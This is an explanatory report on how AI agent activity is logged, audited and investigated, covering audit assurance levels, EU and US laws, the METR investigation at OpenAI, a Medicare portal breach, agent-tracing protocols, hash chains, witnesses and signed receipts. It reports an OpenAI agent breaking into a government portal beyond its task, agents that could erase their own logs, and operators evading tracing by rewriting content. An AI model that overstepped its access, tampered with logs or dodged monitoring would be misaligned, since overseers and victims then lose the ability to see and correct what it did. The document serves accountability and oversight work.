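Sample size matters as well as who chooses the sample. If a fraction *p* of invitations lacks approval, a random sample of *n* invitations will include at least one unapproved invitation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% lack approval, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But if only one invitation in 10,000 lacks approval, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Random samples are therefore useful for checking routine practice but likely to miss a single serious failure.

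An auditor who samples from the agent's log also cannot detect actions missing from that log. For the recruitment agent, the auditor could instead pick 100 interview entries from the calendar company's records and look for each one in the vendor's log. Any entry without a match would suggest that the log is incomplete. This check needs the calendar company's cooperation, which the vendor should arrange in advance.

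*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. A higher level gives more confidence in the auditor's conclusions but, by the paper's rough estimates, requires more time, money and access.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access to records | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Written statements and a limited amount of non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
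| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records and information on past incidents | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin, and authority to examine any system | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion |
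| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of these models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. A level 2 audit can detect negligence and cherry-picked results, but it relies on the sampled areas being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

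The paper is about model developers, and most of the logs it lists come from training and testing. A recruitment vendor could show that recruiters approve invitations without a million-dollar audit. But its auditor would face the same limit, because even a well-chosen sample gives little protection against a vendor that has removed entries from its logs.

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against selective disclosure, such as random sampling of logs, comparison of public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An auditor who asked for the approval field and did not receive it could then report that the vendor had failed to support its claim, instead of omitting the question.

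The paper suggests preventing leaks through controlled inspection on the company's premises and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work, even if its fee does not depend on the result. They want the industry to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors directly, and lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit. If an agent vendor has many customers, they could choose the auditor together and pay through a common fund.

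Audit conclusions can also go out of date quickly, so the paper proposes that they lapse when the conditions behind them change. The recruitment audit should therefore record the model version, logging settings and list of tools at the time. If the vendor later switches models or stops logging approvals, a customer can see that the conclusion no longer applies.

### Three laws on audits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, gives some deployers the strongest audit rights. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function at one of these companies, Article 30 requires the contract to give the company, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.

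The regulation does not mention agent logs, but these rights should cover them. A bank that rents an agent to score loan applications could inspect the vendor's log of those applications. It would have a weaker case for inspecting the recruitment agent's log, since hiring is less likely to count as a critical or important function. A separate regulation on subcontracting, (EU) 2025/532, requires similar rights over subcontractors that support such functions, and the model provider could be one of them.

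If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent report. The bank also needs a retention term in the contract, because a right to inspect records does not by itself stop the supplier from deleting them. A different part of Article 30 may be more useful to investigators. It requires technology suppliers to help with incidents related to their service, free of charge or at a price set in advance, even if the function is not critical.

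Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

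According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. But the audit covers only the developer's compliance with the act, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, so an auditor would rarely need a log of interview invitations. If the recruitment vendor only builds on another company's model, the audit duty would not cover the vendor.

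The arguments about access differ for logs of the developer's own agents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires a developer's published safety framework to address risks from internal use of models, among other subjects, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking either duty requires a sample of internal agent logs. The developer could reply that summaries are enough, and the phrase "reasonably necessary" is too general to determine in advance who is right.

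California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not appear to give them a right to read logs. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, under a title that refers to registering AI auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the 2025 version neither required audits nor prescribed how to carry them out. That version would have created a public list of AI auditors and set minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. If the final law follows the same approach, it could help the recruitment vendor find an auditor, but the auditor would still need the vendor's permission to see anything.

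### Reporting a serious incident under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an investigation starts with a company's mandatory report of a serious incident. An incident is serious if a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could count as a breach of fundamental-rights duties, but one mistaken invitation probably would not.

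The main steps are in Articles 26(5) and 73:

1. A deployer that identifies a serious incident immediately informs the system provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.
2. The system provider reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this.
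3. If necessary, the provider sends an incomplete report first and completes it later.
4. The provider investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority.
5. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The provider has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days in other cases, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The two-day limit also covers a widespread infringement, which involves harm to people in several member states. The time can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week before telling the provider may use up nearly half of the provider's 15 days.

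These steps leave gaps in the records because Article 73 restricts changes to the AI system but does not expressly stop the automatic deletion of its logs, or require anyone to tell the model provider or the calendar company. The employer should therefore ask for a legal hold in its first message to the vendor, and ask the vendor to pass it on to both companies. Article 73 also does not give an independent investigator any right to the logs. The authority can use its own powers to obtain them, but an expert hired by the employer depends on the contract for access.

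The reporting rules will matter little before December 2027, when systems such as the recruitment agent can first count as high-risk. Even then, Sidhu and colleagues note, the Act's definition does not include near misses, where no actual harm occurs, although other high-risk industries record them routinely. If a recruiter cancelled a discriminatory shortlist before anyone was rejected, neither company would have to report it, and the log that explained it could be deleted when its retention period ended.

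### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually deep access to its agent logs after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

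They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the work to seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions and the agents' actions and reasoning, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation.

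The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts. It selected these with a simpler rule, taking every agent of the relevant types whose transcript mentioned a particular storage location. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' full reasoning text. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the storage location itself.

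With both sets of records, METR could test how complete the transcripts were. It drew 100 messages at random from the storage location, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity there. An auditor who looks up calendar entries in the recruitment log would be doing the same kind of check.

Shortly before the investigation, METR published what it thought a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises these requirements, and the table compares them with the access METR received.

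| What METR considered necessary | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None reported; the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

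The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that METR could check its method. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But METR could not rule out that someone or something had altered a few records before it received them.

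Many transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. An investigator who needs AI to read the logs should therefore try to use a model from a company that is not involved, if the log's owner allows it.

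OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use.

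METR also admits that it was aware of a conflict, because it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

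That criticism describes the terms fairly, since OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could edit the result. But the alternative in July 2026 was probably no outside investigation, and the two extra visits made the findings much more reliable. The larger weakness is that all of this depended on OpenAI's consent. A company with more to hide could have refused the second visit, leaving the investigators with 285 transcripts that the company had picked.

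### The Medicare portal: a victim without the log

Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, did not. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), an OpenAI model gained access to non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

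Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports from documents tabled in the Australian parliament that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics after someone asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. About four weeks later, it emailed a public address for security tips, and the agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

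OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI described. Those logs could show the requests that reached the portal, but the agency depended on OpenAI's account, and whatever evidence OpenAI chose to share, to learn what the agent was trying to achieve and whether it had looked for the same data elsewhere.

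At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age. He said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told the agency sooner. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was using AI models to review around 50 petabytes of data for further cases, costing more than US$500,000 a day. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

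OpenAI both provided the model and operated this agent, so there was no separate deployer with its own log and no customer with a contractual right to see OpenAI's. The AI Act's reporting rules would probably not have produced an earlier notice even if the portal had been in Europe, because OpenAI says the breach happened during an evaluation and nobody has reported the kind of harm the Act's definition requires.

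The case also shows how long a log may need to last. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident, and could find it because it still had the records. If the agent had belonged to a customer using OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have deleted the prompts by mid-July. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. A reporting duty would have shortened the four weeks between discovery and notice, but it would not help a victim whose incident the provider never finds.

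### Tracing an unknown agent to an account

A victim who does notice an attack may still not know which company to ask. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect an unidentified agent to an account at a model provider. The victim reports the incident to an authorised body, which could be the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. That body then works with the model providers:

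1. It plants distinctive content where the agent will read it. If the agent accepts messages, the body can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict which pages or systems the agent will visit next.
2. It records when the agent read the content, and sends each participating provider a description of the content and a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window for the planted content.
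4. The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or return the results for further investigation or legal process.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, the planted content can be a unique string, such as an invented reference number in a support message. In the tests, the search found every such string that reached the model. Some strings never reached it because the agent's software first removed parts of the page. The software removed hidden fields more often than visible text.

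An operator trying to avoid detection can rewrite everything before it reaches the model. To handle this, the researchers plant several features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each feature is common, but the combination may be rare within a short window. The body secretly picks *k* features from a longer list, and the provider reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of them. The table gives results for five planted features, where a match requires at least three in conversations and at least four in the other settings.

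| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches among unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features and alters each one it finds. This works well in conversations, where each feature appears in only a few places, but badly on web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. It can also remove details the agent might need for its task. In a separate test with nine planted features, the rewritten conversations lost 28% of their named entities and 27% of their numbers.

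If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. With nine planted features and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search finds only 79% of the marked conversations. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but would be weak evidence by itself in court.

The tests also differed from real use. The conversations were synthetic, the web pages came from a public archive, and the hacking exercises ran in isolation. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. Nobody has reported a trial on a model provider's customer logs.

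A company could abuse a tool that identifies customers, for example by falsely claiming that a journalist's research agent had attacked its website in order to learn the journalist's name. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and record them for later audit. The provider would run the search itself, so the requesting body would not see unrelated sessions, and someone would review the matches before the provider acted on them. These safeguards are sensible, but Chocron and colleagues do not settle who decides which bodies qualify. A platform's abuse team has commercial interests that a court does not, so providers should require a court order before they give such a team a customer's name.

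If the agent is still active, the model provider may need to keep the log for only a few days, because the body plants the content after the harm and can send its request as soon as the agent reads the content. Under zero data retention, the provider would normally have no stored text to search. The protocol also cannot find an agent that runs on its operator's own copy of an open-weight model.

Once an agent has stopped, it is too late to plant a marker, but the researchers note that any long enough passage can serve as one if it is unique within the time window. If Services Australia had noticed the intrusion, it could have taken such a passage from the portal's replies and the time from its server log, then asked model providers to search for both. That would have been a much smaller task than reviewing 50 petabytes, but the providers would still have needed the logs from 18 June.

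The protocol also assumes that the provider searches honestly. That is reasonable when the suspect is a customer, but in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases OpenAI would have been searching its own records for evidence against itself.

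## Using an outside witness or log escrow

Like OpenAI in the Medicare case, the recruitment vendor would have to search its own records if a rejected applicant accused its agent of discrimination. The vendor keeps the fullest log and would have to hand over any entries that count against it. Even an honest vendor cannot easily prove that it has not altered the log.

The agent may also interfere with the log. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence, and report that a US government cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A company can do this by storing the log where the agent has no permission to change or delete entries. But that does not help an outsider who distrusts the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks deployers to make their own logs tamper-evident, which has the same limitation.

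An outside party can help in three ways, which people often confuse:

| Remedy | What the outside party holds | What it can show | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof against alteration | The log's fingerprint and entry count | Whether anyone has changed the log since a certain moment | Restore a deleted entry |
| Independent second record | Its own record of the agent's action | Whether the action matches the company's log | Cover steps that the outside party did not see |
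| Custody | A copy of the log, or the keys to it | What the log contained, even if the company later deletes its copy | Show that the log was complete when the company deposited it |

If a company claims that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", Zhao would test the claim against both a fingerprint that another party holds and a record that the agent does not write. Even if the logs passed both tests, Zhao would not accept the term "tamper-proof", or any conclusion about events that the separate record does not cover.

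### A hash chain with four entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *h*ₙ is its fingerprint, then *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function.

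The table applies this to four entries from the recruitment agent's log. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 has different text | Fingerprint after deleting entry 2 and rebuilding the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recruiter asks for the strongest applicant. | a41c | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | The agent marks down applicant B for a career break. | 7be0 | 52ab | (no entry) |
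| 3 | The agent ranks applicant C first. | 19d5 | d860 | e07d |
| 4 | The recruiter approves an invitation to applicant C. | c3f8 | 0b17 | 5b92 |

Suppose the vendor changes "a career break" to "a missing qualification" but leaves the stored fingerprints as they were. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 52ab for entry 2 instead of the stored 7be0, so the change is obvious.

A more careful vendor deletes entry 2 and recalculates every later fingerprint. The new log has three entries, and all its fingerprints match, so a check of the file alone finds nothing wrong. The vendor could hide the changed wording in the same way. A digital signature would not prevent this if the vendor holds the key, because the vendor could sign the new version.

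Now suppose that before the deletion, a witness had stored the number of entries, four, and the last fingerprint, c3f8. The rebuilt log has three entries and ends in 5b92. If the vendor added a harmless fourth entry to restore the count, the fourth fingerprint would still not be c3f8. The check also works after the log has grown to 900 entries, because the fourth fingerprint should never change. The witness does not need to see any CVs for this check.

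However, the witness cannot tell what entry 2 contained or why it disappeared. A failed storage migration could produce the same mismatch as a deliberate deletion. The applicant would have good reason to distrust the log but have to find the missing text elsewhere.

A witness also cannot detect an event that the software never logged. If the vendor's software had not recorded the markdown, the witness would have stored a count of three, and every later check would have succeeded. A custodian could not detect the omission either, because it receives only what the company sends.

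### Choosing and checking a witness

A witness protects only the entries that exist when it stores the fingerprint. If it stores one once a day, the vendor has up to a day to rewrite a new entry unnoticed. In the system behind *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for witnessed agent logs, witnesses check every five minutes.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a simpler tool, a free Python package by Brian Kuan that adds a hash chain to an existing agent. The package records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, but replaces the raw values with hashes and redacted summaries. This protects applicants' data, but it also means that even a perfect chain would not preserve the text of a CV.

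Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. If agent vendors buy it, the witness will depend on income from the companies whose logs it checks. The witness has fewer ways than an auditor to favour a client, because it stores only two values and makes no judgements. But it could still replace a stored fingerprint to hide a deletion.

Publishing the fingerprint where nobody can withdraw it reduces this risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes using a public blockchain, while *The Agent Record* uses several independent witnesses and no blockchain. For a dispute between the vendor and the employer, it would be enough for the vendor to email the employer the entry count and last fingerprint every evening. This would not satisfy a rejected applicant who suspects both companies, so the companies would also need a witness that neither of them controls.

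*The Agent Record* is useful mainly for its account of how witnessing can go wrong. Several of its rules come from faults that reviewers found in the project's own software:

- A witness's first visit proves little, because it has no earlier fingerprint to compare. A company could exploit this by renaming its log so that the witness treats it as new.
- If a witness refuses to confirm a log because the new version does not extend the old one, the refusal is evidence against the log. Checking software must not count it as a confirmation.
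- A witness must not take the log keeper's public key from the same message that it is checking. A forger could create a new key, sign a false log with it and send both together.

The last rule also matters for the employer, which should get the vendor's public key when it signs the contract, because a key that arrives with the disputed log proves only that the log and the key match.

The draft also recommends that the log keeper return a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. If the entry never appears in the log, whoever holds the receipt can prove the omission. If the log keeper showed different people different versions of the log, those people could discover it by comparing the fingerprints that witnesses confirmed.

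### Receipts from the services an agent calls

To find an event that the vendor's log omits, an investigator needs a record from someone else who saw it. The calendar company has one, but it could change or delete the record, and the employer may have no right to see it.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that turns this kind of record into a signed receipt. In the recruitment case, it would work like this:

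1. The agent carries an authorisation token, a digital pass that contains the employer's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the vendor cannot substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token when it asks the calendar company to create an entry.
3. The calendar company checks the token, carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt of what happened.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the employer can read it, and signs the result with its own key.
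5. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log that outside witnesses monitor.
6. The employer uses the token to find the receipt, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The vendor cannot forge a receipt without the calendar company's signing key. If someone steals that key, the employer can reject any receipt that the public log received after the calendar company revoked the key. Figuera uses the time recorded by the public log, because a thief could put a false date in the receipt.

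The receipt records the type of action, the time and whether the request succeeded. It includes the request and the reply only as hashes, so it does not show which applicant received the invitation. If the vendor later produces a request that names applicant C, the employer can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If nobody has kept the request, the employer can prove only that the agent made some call at that time.

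Outsiders cannot read the receipt's contents, but they can see which service signed it and a reference derived from the token, so they could count how often the calendar company handled requests under the same token. Anyone who has the token itself can find all the receipts linked to it.

Figuera counts any API as a service that could issue receipts, so a model provider could issue them too. Its receipts would contain hashes of the prompt and output but not the text, which could suit customers with zero data retention. An employer could use the hashes to check whether the vendor's copy of a prompt was genuine. Without such receipts, Sello would not cover the ranking of applicants, which happens before the agent contacts the calendar company.

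Figuera tested the cryptography on a laptop with a simulated public log. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A receipt was less than half a kilobyte, and the laptop could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These results suggest that computing demands would not prevent adoption. The tests did not measure the delay of sending receipts to a real public log or involve real calendar companies or employers.

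If the calendar company does not take part, there is no receipt, and the employer is left with the vendor's log and whatever the calendar company agrees to share. Several other failures are possible even if it does take part:

- The agent can act through a service that issues no receipts. The employer would see nothing and could not tell this apart from an idle agent.
- The vendor and the calendar company can agree to create a false receipt. This becomes harder if the action involves several independent services.
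- The public log can return ten receipts when it holds 20. Each one would pass every check, so the employer would have to download the whole log, search several logs or obtain a signed statement that the results are complete.
- The employer can lose its decryption key, which makes all its earlier receipts unreadable.

Figuera acknowledges that no service uses Sello and that services currently have no reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make payment depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. He cites Articles 12 and 26 of the AI Act as a possible basis for regulation, but these articles bind system providers and deployers, not tool vendors. Lawmakers would need a new rule to make a tool vendor, such as a calendar company, sign receipts, although a large deployer might persuade one to do so by contract.

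He also compares Sello with seven similar projects and concludes that none of them has the receiving service sign the record. Signet may be an exception, because elsewhere he describes a version in which the tool's server signs its responses with its own key. In most of the other projects, the company that runs the agent controls the signing key, so the receipts would not settle an accusation against that company.

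### Third-party recording and the draft standards

AEGIS, a protocol by Li, assigns recording to a third party instead of the service the agent calls. A single recorder could follow an agent across several platforms, which might be easier than persuading every tool vendor to issue receipts. But the recorder can include only what it receives. If the vendor's software controls which events are sent, AEGIS, like a hash chain, cannot reveal the events left out.

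Li reviewed 25 earlier systems and found that none met all six core requirements. Raters agreed little on the 42 ratings that Li checked (weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings seldom differed by more than one step, so the general finding may hold, but the exact scores are unreliable. Li also published working software with 202 tests, which cover tampering and compliance with the protocol. The tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show whether companies would use it or a court would accept its records.

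Nian and colleagues describe a different system, also named Aegis. This firewall checks an agent's tool calls before they run and keeps a signed hash chain of its decisions. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It runs alongside the agent's own software, so a company that used it would still control the log.

Several people have also submitted draft standards for agent logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An individual draft is only a proposal and has no standing as a standard. It expires after six months at most, and the IETF's standard notice tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress". *The Agent Record* is one of these individual drafts. The others in this group include:

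- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common signed format for messages, tool calls and reasoning text. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum. Their version of February 2026 expired in August.
- A draft on agent audit trails, which its author submitted to the IETF, combines a hash chain with timestamps from an outside source. It would leave a marker in place of deleted personal data so that the rest of the chain can still be checked.
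- Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes an archive that contains an agent's log, a signature and the software to check them.
- A draft on evidence of agents' actions, also submitted to the IETF, asks for records that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation and that make omissions detectable.

The AIVS archive would be convenient for an employer that has no checking software of its own. Stone claims that the archive lets anyone verify that every action is accounted for, but a hash chain cannot reveal an action the agent never logged. A dishonest vendor could also supply altered checking software with an altered log, so the employer should use its own copy of the software and a key it received earlier.

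An IETF working group has adopted one draft, AIMS, so it is further along than the others. Zhao notes that it requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But it is still a draft, and a vendor might claim to meet that requirement with a chain that no outsider has witnessed. A contract that relies on any of these drafts should include a copy of the relevant version, since the draft may change or expire.

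### The precedent in US broker-dealer rules

US financial regulators have long experience requiring outsiders to guarantee access to a company's records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains how the rule worked and why the SEC changed it.

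Under the old rule, a broker-dealer that kept required records only electronically had to hire a third party with access to its storage system. The third party promised in writing to give regulators the information they needed to download the records, and filed that promise with the body that examined the firm, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). If the firm failed to produce a record after reasonable notice, the third party had to produce it.

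The third party needed access to the records but did not have to store a copy, so this arrangement was not log escrow. The old rule included an "Escrow Option", but it covered the file formats, source code and other information needed to read the records, not the records themselves. The SEC removed this option in 2022 after receiving no comments on its proposal to do so.

The SEC originally planned to replace the third party with a senior officer of the firm. Commenters had told it that the requirement was outdated and that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". Others wanted to keep the third party. NCC Group argued that firms had a clear incentive to cooperate if regulators could get the records without the firms' help. 17a-4, LLC said that its regular meetings with clients helped their compliance and technical staff understand how the firm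 kept its records. 17a-4, LLC had a commercial interest in keeping the requirement, but its point about preparing staff is reasonable.

The SEC ultimately let firms either keep an unaffiliated third party or name an executive officer who has access to the records, personally or through specialists on the staff. The officer can appoint up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible for the promise. According to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), broker-dealers had to comply by 3 May 2023.

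The officer option works well when a firm cannot find its own records, but less well when the firm wants to hide them, because the officer works for the firm. The SEC can accept that risk more easily than a rejected applicant can, because the SEC can examine broker-dealers itself. For the recruitment agent, a named executive at the vendor would be a useful contact for requests but a poor substitute for an outside witness.

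The SEC also relaxed its rule against altering records, which had required firms to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Firms may now instead use a system that records every change and deletion, with the time and, if applicable, the person responsible, and that lets them recreate the original. This option suits ordinary software better, but it doesn't require anyone outside the firm to witness the record of changes.

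### Cloud storage and unpaid bills

A separate part of Rule 17a-4 covers companies that hold records for a broker-dealer. Such a company traditionally had to promise to let the SEC examine the records and to supply copies. Cloud companies objected that they often could not, because their customers encrypted the files and held the keys. The SEC replied that a cloud company could still block its customer's access.

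Since the amendments, a cloud company can make a narrower promise if the broker-dealer has independent access to its records, meaning that the firm can open, decrypt and copy them without the cloud company's help. The cloud company must acknowledge that the records belong to the firm. It must also help regulators, and any trustee liquidating a failed broker-dealer, as far as it can, and must not obstruct them.

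This distinction would be useful for agent logs. If an employer can download and decrypt its whole log from rented storage, the storage company needs only to promise not to block access. If the employer has to ask the vendor for each export, the vendor should promise to hand over the log.

The SEC also stated that a contract may not allow a storage company to withhold or delete a broker-dealer's required records for non-payment. FINRA staff had found contracts that allowed deletion, typically when the firm owed fees. If the records are deleted too early, the broker-dealer breaks the rule, and the storage company may also be liable.

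In the 1970s, the SEC found that records were not always available when a broker-dealer or its service company was in financial trouble. It adopted the duty for outside record holders in 1977, partly because some service companies refused to surrender records over unpaid fees. An agent vendor that runs out of money could cause the same problem for its customers, so an escrow contract should let the log holder recover unpaid fees as a debt but not delete the log because of them.

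### Three ways to arrange log escrow

Log escrow means storing logs, or the keys to them, with a third party that releases them only on agreed conditions. The table lists suggested terms for the recruitment vendor and the employer.

| Question | A custodian stores the full encrypted log | The vendor stores the log and several holders share the key | An expert copies the log after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
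| What triggers release? | A court order, a valid request from an authority, both companies' consent or the vendor's insolvency | The same events, once enough keyholders agree | A complaint or incident report that meets the contract's definition |
| Who decides? | The custodian, using a written list, with an arbitrator for disputes | The keyholders, by an agreed minimum number | Either company can demand the copy, and an arbitrator decides who may read it |
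| Who pays? | Both companies, in advance | Both companies, through a small annual fee to each keyholder | The company that asks, subject to a later decision on fault |
| How serious is the breach risk? | High if the custodian also has the key, lower if it does not | Lower, because a thief needs the log and enough parts of the key | Limited to the records of one incident |
| What if the third party depends on the vendor for income? | It may delay release or interpret the conditions narrowly | A keyholder may refuse to help, but others can replace it | The expert may accept an incomplete copy |

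Of these, only the full deposit preserves the text if the vendor deletes its own log. It is also the most expensive and creates another large store of personal data, for which the custodian would have its own data protection duties. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a high-value target, so the custodian should not hold the whole key. But if the vendor alone holds the key, nobody else can read the log that the custodian preserves.

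Splitting the key avoids both problems. A straight line illustrates one method, Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The employer receives the value 10 at *x* = 1, the vendor receives 13 at *x* = 2, and an independent lawyer receives 16 at *x* = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key at *x* = 0, but one point alone is consistent with any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic to make the key impractical to guess.

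If the vendor keeps the encrypted log itself, a shared key mainly protects confidentiality. The vendor can still delete the file or refuse to hand it over, leaving the keyholders with nothing to decrypt. The vendor also needs a readable copy of recent entries to monitor the agent, so the encrypted archive would be an additional copy. This design therefore works only with a witness, and even the witness could not recover a deleted file.

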